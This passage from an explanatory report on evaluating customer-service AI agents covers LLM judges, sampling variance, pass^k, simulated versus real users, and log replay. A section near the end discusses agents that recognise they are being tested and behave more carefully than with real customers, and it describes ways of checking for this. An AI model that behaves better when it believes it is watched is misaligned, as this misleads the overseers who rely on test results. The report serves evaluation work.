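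A random sample of a good agent's conversations contains few bad ones, so the estimate of specificity is rough. The developer can label extra conversations that the judge failed, but must then weight the results, because choosing by verdict distorts the error rates. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) sampled by verdict in this way when they checked a simulated customer in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. Two LLM judges flagged 6.3% of the customer's follow-up messages for unsupported or contradictory claims. People then reviewed 60 flagged and 60 unflagged messages, confirmed about half of the flags and found no faults among the unflagged messages. Weighting these results by how common each group was gives an overall rate of about 3%. However, finding no faults in 60 messages is compatible with a true rate of up to 6% among the unflagged ones, so the overall rate could be well above 3%.

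All these methods treat the human labels as correct. But Im's two annotators agreed on only 74% of conversations, even after narrowing their question about the shop's policy, so the correct label can be unclear. Rating scales also need more human labels than pass-or-fail verdicts, because a judge has 20 error rates to estimate on a five-point scale and only two on pass or fail.

### Scenarios, conversations and verdicts

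The scenarios, conversations and verdicts each add chance variation to the score. With S scenarios, R conversations for each and J verdicts on each conversation, the variance of the raw score is

vs/S + vr/(S × R) + vj/(S × R × J)

where vs measures how much scenarios differ in difficulty, vr how much repeated conversations from one scenario differ, and vj how much repeated verdicts on one transcript differ.

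Suppose vs = 0.09, vr = 0.10 and vj = 0.02. They add up to 0.21, the variance of a pass-or-fail result with a 70% pass rate. When vj is 0.02, two verdicts on the same transcript differ 4% of the time.

| Design | Conversations | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios run once | 100 | 4.6 |
| 100 scenarios run once, five verdicts each | 100 | 4.4 |
| 100 scenarios run five times | 500 | 3.4 |
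| 500 scenarios run once | 500 | 2.0 |

Adding new scenarios reduces the standard error more than repeating existing ones, just as adding new questions helps more than rewording existing ones. Even unlimited repeats of 100 scenarios would leave a standard error of 3.0 points. A common mistake is to treat 500 conversations from 100 scenarios as 500 independent results, which gives a standard error of 2.0 points instead of the correct 3.4.

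Measurements on fixed test sets support spreading the budget. On MMLU, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that repeating every call three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a planned mix of questions and wordings. On a programming benchmark, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that differences between tasks made up 59 to 95% of the variance, depending on the model, so even unlimited repeats could reduce the standard error by at most 23%. Regrading usually helps least because scores vary less between gradings than between responses, as Shaik and colleagues found. Some judges are noisier than the one in the example, though. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports that 13.6% of verdicts flipped at a temperature of 1.

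Estimating the three variances still requires repeats. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that a test can't measure its own noise if it runs everything only once. The shop could run a small pilot with three conversations per scenario and two verdicts per conversation.

Repeats also matter more when the developer compares two versions of an agent on the same scenarios. If both versions find the same scenarios equally hard, the differences in difficulty cancel out. With 100 scenarios, the standard error of the comparison is then 4.9 points with one run per scenario and 2.2 with five. In practice, some scenarios will suit one version better than the other, so the differences cancel only partly.

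Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this kind of noise by running each of 12 agent setups ten times on 500 programming tasks. Depending on the setup, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to zero didn't help. With typical noise, reliably detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine full runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. The tasks had no simulated user, whose varying messages would add to the noise.

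### Errors that more runs can't remove

The variance formula covers only random error, not how strict a particular judge is. Zhu and colleagues compared the two on MindEval, a test in which models counsel simulated patients in 50 scenarios. For GPT-5.2, picking one of five judges at random added a variance of 0.132 to the average score on a five-point scale, while all other sources together added about 0.006. Running ten times as many scenarios would reduce only the 0.006.

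Their remedy is to rotate the judges, so that each conversation gets one verdict and every judge grades an equal share. This costs no more than using one judge throughout. On MT-Bench, with five verdicts per question, a single judge disagreed with the full panel about the best model in 51% of trials, compared with 20% for rotation. If the shop only compares two versions of its agent, a judge's general strictness cancels out because it affects both equally, but a bias toward one version's style remains. *Ask Which, Not How Good* shows that only more judges can average out that bias.

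An unrealistic simulated user causes the same kind of error. If simulated customers volunteer facts that real ones leave out, running more conversations gives a more precise estimate of how the agent performs with unusually helpful customers. A developer using the most favourable simulator in the Carnegie Mellon study, with a standard error of 2.0 points, would report about 78%, give or take 4 points, although the rate with people was about 64%.

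Some other simulators also have large errors by this standard. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports outcome calibration errors on τ-bench of 18.8 points for GPT-5.5, 13.5 for a trained simulator called Osim-8B and 6.9 for its own MIMESIS-9B. The last figure is below the 8.1-point difference between separate groups of people in the Carnegie Mellon study, so it may be mostly chance. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the other two.

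Such an error can reverse a decision. In *AutoSim* (2026), a search engine scored 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 with a simulated user's queries, which averaged 28 words, but only 0.02 with real users' queries. A developer who relied on the simulated user and required a score of at least 0.05 would have released a search engine that mostly failed. Adding a second simulator might not reveal the problem, because, as *Wrong Together* (2026) warns, simulators can agree by sharing an error. Human labels on simulated conversations correct the judge's grading but not the simulated customer's behaviour, so the developer needs some conversations with real people.

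### Succeeding every time

An average success rate also doesn't show whether the agent handles the same request reliably. To measure reliability, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits work like programming, where a developer can test several attempts and keep the best.

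If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on a task and the attempts are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. An agent that averages 90% across several tasks can have a pass^8 higher than 43%. For example, if it always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on a tenth, its pass^8 is also 90%.

To estimate pass^k, the developer runs each task n times, with n at least as large as k, and counts the successes, c. The estimate for the task is

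C(c,k) / C(n,k)

Faghih and colleagues apply this formula to wordings, and the developer averages it over tasks. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of eight successes in ten attempts. Only one of the 45 possible sets of eight attempts contains no failure, so the estimate is 2.2%. But an agent with a true success rate of 80% has a pass^8 of 17%. The estimate for one task is very noisy, because nine successes would have given 20% and ten 100%. It is right on average, so it works for a test with many tasks but not for judging a single one.

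The shortcut (c/n)ᵏ gives 17% in this example but tends to be too high. Li and colleagues used it for their main results because the standard estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes. With n = k = 20, the standard estimate is the share of tasks that an agent solved in all 20 attempts. The table gives that share for their 507 tasks in areas such as shopping, travel and insurance. The agents talked to a simulated customer, and a program checked the final database.

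| Agent's model | Average success | Solved 20 times out of 20 | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% | 91.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 45.6% | 71.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 13.4% | 93.9% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average score, but Opus had nearly twice as many tasks that it solved on every attempt. Its failures were concentrated in particular tasks, including 106 that it never solved. Concentrated failures are easier to deal with because the developer can find those tasks and send similar requests to a person. Kimi-K3 could solve almost any task, but few of them reliably.

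The simulated customer in this test was always cooperative and had instructions to stick to its facts. Its wording varied between runs, but it never deliberately gave a wrong order number or lost its temper. These figures therefore probably overstate how reliable the agents would be with the shoe shop's third customer.

An LLM judge makes pass^k harder to measure because its mistakes accumulate across the k trials. If an agent succeeds every time but the judge wrongly fails 5% of good conversations at random, the agent will be marked as passing all of eight trials only 66% of the time. An end-state check avoids this problem on tasks where it can be used, provided the stored answer is right.

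### What to report

Several recent checklists cover the judge. *LLJ Cards* (2026) asks for its model version, settings, instructions and scoring method, and for how the developer tested it. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) asks whether the judge's scores are too high or too low on average, and how reliable the human labels are. Fiedler wants developers to say whether models shared a labelled sample and which sources of randomness an interval includes. A test with simulated users needs further details. For the shoe shop, a full report would state:

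1. **The claim.** The report says what counts as success and for whom, for example "the correct refund and accurate information, with simulated customers". It doesn't present this as the success rate with real customers.
2. **The scenarios.** It says where they came from, how many there are and what share involve vague, angry or mistaken customers.
3. **The simulated user.** It names the model and version, includes the instructions, and gives the rate of customer errors and the number of conversations rerun. It also describes any comparison with real people, or says that there was none.
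4. **The judge.** It gives the details that *LLJ Cards* lists, says what the judge could see besides the transcript, and names the requirements that an end-state check covered instead.
5. **The human-labelled sample.** It says how the developer chose the conversations, how many were good and bad, and how often the people agreed. It gives sensitivity and specificity for each kind of customer, with intervals.
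6. **The scores.** It gives raw and corrected results for each kind of customer as well as overall, and names the correction method. If the test includes rewordings, it adds the score for the worst one.
7. **The uncertainty.** It gives the numbers of scenarios, conversations and verdicts, and an interval that treats conversations from one scenario as related. For a comparison of two agents, it gives an interval for the difference.
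8. **Reliability.** Like Bjarnason and colleagues, it reports average success, pass@k and pass^k together, with the value of k, the number of attempts and the estimator.
9. **Changes made along the way.** If the developer adjusted the judge's instructions after seeing results, the report gives the judge's error rates on labelled conversations that played no part in the adjustment.

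## Fixed test sets, simulated users and real people compared

Even after correcting for the judge's mistakes, a test may not predict what will happen with real customers. To find out, researchers have to give people the same tasks and models that the automated tests use. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run from Oxford, that did this for medical advice. The trial compared the results of people using the models with results from simulated users, exam questions and the models working alone.

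### Medical advice for 1,298 people

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. For each one, they agreed on the best course of action, using a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Each participant read one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind that choice. Each group produced 600 responses in the autumn of 2024. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and then had a language model play the patient in 300 conversations.

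| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group at choosing an action, and they did worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

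Much of the loss happened before the model gave any advice. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of the conversations with people, probably because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the person added more later in only seven of those. People then failed to use many of the good suggestions they received. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and people's final lists were only slightly more accurate (39%).

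The simulated patients reproduced a little over half of the drop in naming conditions and none of the drop in choosing an action. They also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, they chose the right action in either all ten simulated conversations or none, so repeating such a simulation ten times adds very little information.

Bean and colleagues checked whether the scenarios that were hard for simulated patients were also hard for people. For each model, they fitted a line relating people's success rates to those of simulated patients. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario 10 points easier for simulated patients was also 10 points easier for people. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action. For naming conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated results did not help predict which scenarios people would find hard.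 Each line was fitted to only ten scenarios, with a margin of error between 0.25 and 0.51. That is precise enough to rule out a slope of 1, but not a moderate relationship. The slopes for the course of action may also be low partly because the simulated rates varied between 0 and 100%. A simulator that ranked the scenarios correctly by difficulty but exaggerated the differences would produce a low slope.

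Exam questions were no better at predicting people's results. The researchers picked 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams. The models' exam scores were higher than people's results in 56 of 60 comparisons and largely unrelated to them. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. The exam questions described different cases from the scenarios, so a poor match isn't surprising. The models' own results on the scenarios are a fairer example of a fixed test, but for naming conditions they were still 60 percentage points higher than people's results.

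Simulated users are probably a better stand-in for real people in refund conversations than they were in the trial. A language model playing a patient knows a lot of medicine, so it can pick the right condition from a list of suggestions when most people can't. A customer whose shoes don't fit doesn't need that kind of expertise. The shop's agent also issues the refund itself, while each participant in the trial had to work out a final answer from the conversation. But the shop's customers leave out facts just as the participants did, and they can misunderstand an explanation of their options.

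All three models date from 2024, and later studies don't settle whether newer ones do better with the public. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (August 2026) still relies on the Oxford trial for this point. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure in consumer health AI* (2026) tested newer models but had no human participants. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (October 2026) described a hospital study in which physicians watched every chat. They never had to stop a chat on the preset safety grounds, though in up to six chats they stepped in with a correction or an addition. Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether the chatbot helped.

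### Exam questions as conversations

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) made the comparison with 396 questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a test set that many developers already use. People answered the questions by chatting with GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and earned a ten-cent bonus for each correct answer.

On its own, GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points. When people used the models, the lead shrank to 9 points, or to 5 if they had first tried the question without help. People using GPT-4o were less accurate than the model alone on 57% of the questions and more accurate on 15%. With Llama, they were less accurate on 39% and more accurate on 44%, partly because they noticed some of its mistakes. A shop that used fixed test scores to choose between a cheap and an expensive model could therefore pay for an advantage that its customers hardly notice.

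In only 34% of the conversations did the exchange resemble the original test, where the person restated the question almost exactly, the model answered and the person submitted that answer. Chang and colleagues looked at over 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o always got right alone. The model had given the correct answer in only 36% of them. In most of these conversations, the person had not opened by closely restating the question, and had often asked a related one that left out an important detail.

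The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o to play the user, training it on the human conversations for 60% of the questions and testing it on the rest. The table compares how well each method predicted people's success on individual questions.

| Method | Correlation, GPT-4o | Average error, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Average error, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test, model answers with one letter | 0.30 | 31 points | 0.21 | 40 points |
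| Fixed test, model answers freely | 0.49 | 20 points | 0.61 | 20 points |
| Simulated user, prompt only | 0.41 | 19 points | 0.39 | 23 points |
| Simulated user trained on human conversations | 0.63 | 15 points | 0.65 | 17 points |

The prompted simulator was no better overall than the fixed test with free answers, and with Llama it was clearly worse. Chang and colleagues found that the simulator couldn't reproduce human mistakes. Training helped, but for Llama the correlation was only 0.04 higher than the fixed test's. The training data also included conversations with both models the simulator later helped to test, so the result doesn't show that it would work with a new model.

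These questions suit a fixed test unusually well because each contains everything needed to answer it. The shoe shop's vague customer leaves out some of what's needed, and a fixed test can't measure what happens after the first reply. Still, a developer with no human data to train or check a simulator shouldn't assume that simulated conversations predict results better than stored questions.

### Right order, wrong success rate

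The evidence for simulated users is more favourable when the aim is to rank assistants. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on maths problems or documents such as emails and blog posts. GPT-4o then simulated each person from a profile that included the length of their messages, how they gave feedback and what they already knew. Another copy of GPT-4o rated the assistants.

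The profiles raised the correlation between simulated and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. Each correlation covers 27 groups of conversations, one for each combination of the nine assistants with three levels of difficulty for maths or three types of document. Some of the agreement may come from hard problems getting lower ratings, whichever assistant was helping. The profiles also came from the conversations that the simulator was imitating, so a shop would have them only for past customers.

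Simulated users can match people's average preferences and still predict individual preferences poorly. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models and ranked them, and GPT-4o played each person from that person's self-description. The simulated users' overall preferences correlated at 0.98 with the human ones, though a high correlation is easier to reach with four models than with many. But each simulated user picked its person's favourite model only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

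*AutoSim* tests whether greater realism improves a ranking. It simulates a search engine user, with one part that writes queries and another that judges the results. The judging part ranked twelve search systems much as human assessors had, with Kendall's τ at 0.66, 0.91 and 0.91 on three yearly collections. *AutoSim* then fine-tuned the query-writing part until classifiers could no longer tell its messages from human ones. The ranking stayed the same, which was almost inevitable because the ranking depended on the judging part.

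On the harder collection, training the simulator cut its overestimate of search quality from 0.136 to 0.014, and the remaining error is small enough to be due to chance. The original overestimate could have led a developer to release a failing search engine. When human queries found nothing relevant, the untrained simulator's queries still found something relevant 57% of the time, compared with 14% for the trained simulator's. Telling the simulator to write short queries removed only about a third of the error. However, the human queries came from the organisers of the test collection, and ordinary users may search differently.

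The rankings were also less reliable for similar systems. Among the six closest in quality, τ fell to 0.33 on one collection but was 0.87 on another. This matters for developers comparing two versions of one agent, since the versions are nearly always similar.

*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, October 2026) found an even larger gap between how well a model reproduces the order of people's results and how well it reproduces the actual rates. The paper repeated a study called Rel-A.I., in which 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to use it or look the matter up. The answers covered five subjects and expressed strong, moderate or weak certainty. Qwen 72B, an open model from 2024, ranked the 15 combinations by reliance in nearly the same order as people had, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but its reliance rates were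 off by an average of 31 percentage points.

A simulator could get most of the order right, and so reach a high correlation, just by reacting to the wording, because people relied on 83 to 90% of the answers that expressed strong certainty and on 6 to 15% of those that expressed weak certainty. Subject mattered much less. Mistral Small, the model whose rates were closest to people's, misjudged the differences between subjects by 8.3 points on average, while assuming that subject made no difference would have given an error of 4.6 points.

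A simple calculation shows when a simulator with the wrong success rates still gives the right order. Suppose an agent succeeds with a share e of customers who volunteer the facts it needs, and with a share h of those who have to be asked. If a share w of customers volunteer the facts, the overall rate is

success rate = w × e + (1 − w) × h

Suppose w is 40% for real customers and 90% for simulated ones.

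| Agent | Volunteers facts (e) | Has to be asked (h) | Simulated customers | Real customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 74.0% |
| B | 85% | 50% | 81.5% | 64.0% |
| C | 97% | 45% | 91.8% | 65.8% |

The simulation overstates the scores of both A and B by 17.5 points but gets the difference between them exactly right, because A is 10 points better than B with each kind of customer. It puts C slightly ahead of A, although A is 8 points better with real customers, because C is weak at asking for missing facts and the simulation rarely tests that.

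The ranking is most reliable when one agent is better with every kind of customer, and least reliable when a change to the agent affects exactly the behaviour that the simulator gets wrong. For example, Chen found that after a sales pitch, real customers weighed up the purchase 45% of the time and simulated ones 75%. A test with simulated customers would therefore favour an agent that pitches harder. The shop can reduce this risk by comparing agents separately for each kind of customer, as the table does, instead of relying on one overall score.

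### Practical differences between the methods

Besides accuracy, a developer choosing a method needs quick results after each change and a way to find out why the agent failed.

| | Fixed test set | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Identical inputs | Same scenarios, new messages | New people or practised ones |
| Cost of one conversation | One model reply | About $0.10 | About $5 to $7 |
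| Rare behaviour | If one message can express it | If the developer thinks of it | Only by luck in a small trial |
| Leakage into training data | Likely for public sets | Scenarios can leak | Little risk |
| Saturation | Fastest | Slower | Slowest |
| Finding the cause of a failure | Easiest | Requires reruns | Possible to ask the person |

The costs come from SimulatorArena, where a human conversation cost $5.33 for maths and $6.50 for documents, compared with $0.09 and $0.10 for the best simulators. Those human conversations took more than 20 minutes, so a shorter one, such as a refund request, should cost less.

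Human results are also hard to repeat. In 34 cases, two people in SimulatorArena worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, and in 12 of those cases only one person reached the right answer. A developer who reruns a small trial after a change could easily mistake such differences for an effect of the change.

Small trials will also miss most rare behaviour. If one customer in 200 swaps two digits of an order number, a trial with 100 people has only a 39% chance of including even one. The shop can simulate fifty such customers right away, but only if someone has thought of the problem. A log of 10,000 past conversations would also contain about fifty, along with mistakes that nobody had imagined.

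Leakage means that test questions, often with their answers, have entered a model's training data. If a share L of the questions has leaked and the model gets all of those right, its score is

score = L + (1 − L) × true success rate

If a fifth of the questions have leaked and a model answers all of those correctly, a true success rate of 70% becomes a score of 76%. The difference between two such models also shrinks by a fifth. Outsiders can't easily measure how often questions leak, and Lunardi and colleagues' comparison of older and newer benchmarks was inconclusive.

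Simulated users write new messages each time, but their scenarios and expected outcomes are stored like any other test. If those leak, an agent could learn that the furious customer's order number is always wrong. A private test set avoids public leakage, but the shop can still spoil it by adjusting the agent's instructions until the agent passes all fifty stored questions. Testing the agent on a second set, which nobody looks at while making changes, would reveal this.

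A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them. For example, models get nearly perfect scores on the medical exams in Bean and colleagues' trial. School maths is also saturated, but GPT-5.5 did much worse on it when Tack and colleagues had the user change their mind, so turning a saturated test into conversations can make it useful again.

Simulated tests can saturate too, especially when the score is a vague rating. Dou and colleagues used their best simulators to test 18 assistants. For help with documents, 17 of the 18 had average ratings between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10, and the small Llama 3.1 8B was only 0.26 points below GPT-5. In the maths conversations, where a program could check the final answer, Llama scored 46% and GPT-5 scored 90%.

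The cause of a failure is easiest to find with a fixed test, because the developer can change one thing and send the same message again. In a simulation, the simulated customer, the agent or the judge could have caused the failure. Human trials have the same problem, but the developer can ask the participants what they meant and understood.

### Replaying stored conversations

A developer can also replay real conversations from the logs. The logs provide realistic wording without a new trial, and they include requests that nobody would have thought to write down.

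*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) applies this idea to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details automatically removed, to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. For GPT-5.4, the researchers made their predictions without knowing the outcomes. The data exclude business customers and API use, so the forecasts mostly represent ordinary users who let OpenAI use their chats. A support agent's log would have similar gaps if some customers refused permission.

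Replay works well for testing a single reply. The developer cuts a logged conversation just before one of the agent's messages, has the new agent write that message, and grades it. But the conversation before the cut includes the old agent's replies. If the new agent would have asked for the order number at the start, it might never have reached the confused situation in the log.

Replaying several turns has the same problem as using scripted customers. If the new agent asks whether the customer wants a refund or another size and the stored reply is "4471, I think", the reply makes no sense, and neither does anything after it. A good agent might ask again and still fail, because the next stored message is a reply to another question it never asked.

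Longer conversations are more likely to contain a mismatch. If a stored message still fits the new agent's reply 80% of the time, the chance that four in a row fit is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Stored messages fit best when the new agent behaves like the old one, so a developer who discards the conversations that contain a mismatch will keep the ones least likely to show what has changed.

Freezing a simulated conversation doesn't solve this, because the simulated customer's messages also depended on the agent's replies. Frozen conversations are still useful for reproducing a failure at a known point and for checking a judge, since the transcript should stay the same while the judge's instructions change. When the conversation needs a user who can react, the developer can replay the stored messages until one no longer fits, then let a simulated user continue with the same facts and goal.

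Chen used replay to test the simulator instead of the agent. The simulator wrote only the next message after a real history, so any difference from the real customer's message came from the simulator. The shop could do the same with its own logs before relying on simulated customers, although this wouldn't measure how small errors add up over a whole conversation.

Testing agents that use tools requires the underlying data as well as the messages. A refund request from March only makes sense with the order database as it was in March. The shop would have to save the relevant records with each conversation or rebuild them, and move the dates so that "twelve days ago" is still true.

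### When the agent recognises a test

Simulated customers are easy to recognise, as the classifiers in the ConvApparel study showed. A capable agent might notice the same signs, and if it behaves more carefully when it detects a test, the result won't apply to real customers.

Developers look for this by checking what their models write. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares how often the model writes that it is being tested during safety evaluations and during real use. A higher rate in the evaluations suggests that they look artificial. The report also warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low rate doesn't prove that the test is convincing.

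A model's suspicion that it is being tested can be harmless. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes signs of a test in the task from signs in the environment. If a strange task occurs equally often in tests and in real use, it should raise the same suspicion in both, and the test remains representative. The researchers collected records of the institute's staff using a programming agent for real work. They either showed a model one real record and one from a test and asked which was the test, or had it read a single record and then asked about it.

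For the shoe shop, a furious message with the wrong order number is a sign in the task. Real customers send such messages, so the shop has no reason to make the simulated ones less odd. An order database with only twelve customers, or one where every email address ends in "example.com", is a sign in the environment. The shop should remove signs like these first, because they exist only in the test.

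Tests built from real traffic should look less artificial than handwritten ones, which is partly why the ChatGPT study compares the two. Tests built from real traffic can still look artificial if the tools return invented results.

An agent that recognises a test may not behave differently. To check, the shop could run the same refund scenarios twice, once in an obviously artificial setting and once with the signs of a test removed, and compare how often the agent follows the refund policy. If the rates are the same, recognition probably isn't distorting the score. If the agent follows the policy more often in the artificial setting, the simulated success rate is too high, and adding more scenarios won't correct it.

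### A combined test for the returns agent

The shoe shop can use the cheapest method that can answer each question. A fixed test is enough when the right answer depends only on one message and the order database. The shop needs simulated users when the answer depends on how the customer responds, and real people when it depends on what a customer understands or decides.

| Question | Test | When to run it |
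|---|---|---|
| Does the agent apply the limit correctly 29, 30 and 31 days after delivery? | Fixed test set | Every change |
| Does it make the same decision when the request has typos or other wording? | Fixed test set with wording variants | Every change |
| Does it take the right first step with messages that real customers sent? | Replayed opening messages | Every change |
| Does it get the missing facts from a vague customer and then finish the job? | Simulated users | Before each release |
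| Does it notice the wrong order number and refund only the right order? | Simulated users with an end-state check | Before each release |
| Do customers understand how much money they will get back, and when? | Human trial | After major changes |
| How often do customers end up with the right outcome? | Human trial | After major changes |

Opening messages are the safest part of the log to replay because they don't depend on anything an agent said. The shop could store 200 of them, with personal details removed, and check whether the new agent looks up the order, asks which order the customer means or points out a mismatch.

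For the simulation, 100 scenarios would be a reasonable start. They should include customers who give up, change their minds or refuse to look for the order number. The shop should run the old and new agents on the same scenarios and compare the results for each kind of customer. Running each scenario three times would also show whether the agent handles the same request reliably.

A small human trial is better at checking the simulator than at choosing between agents. With 100 human conversations and a success rate near 64%, the standard error is 4.8 points, small enough to detect an error like the one in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, where the most favourable simulator overstated the rate by 14 points. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two agents, the shop would need about 330 conversations with each. At SimulatorArena's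 prices, 100 conversations cost roughly $530 to $650, and the 660 needed to compare two agents cost $3,500 to $4,300.

With only 100 conversations, the shop should choose the mix of customers deliberately. It could give half the conversations to vague or mistaken customers, even if they make up only a fifth of its traffic, and weight the results by actual traffic when calculating the overall rate. If simulated and human results agree for tidy requests but not for vague ones, the shop can keep using simulation for the tidy requests while it revises the instructions for simulating vague customers. With 50 conversations of each kind, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so only a large disagreement would be clear.

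Customers with a real return would be better participants than people acting out a scenario, because they know their own shoes and can lose interest. An employee could approve each of their refunds before the agent issues it, much as the physicians watched the chats in Google's study. The shop would have to record what the agent tried to do as well as what the employee allowed, because otherwise the employee's corrections would raise the agent's score.

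Each failure with real people can become a new test. If the agent misreads an opening message, the shop should add that message to the fixed set with the correct first step. If the failure comes later in the conversation, the shop should write a scenario with the same facts and misunderstanding, and check that the old agent fails it in simulation too. If the old agent passes, the simulated customer is probably leaving out whatever caused the failure.
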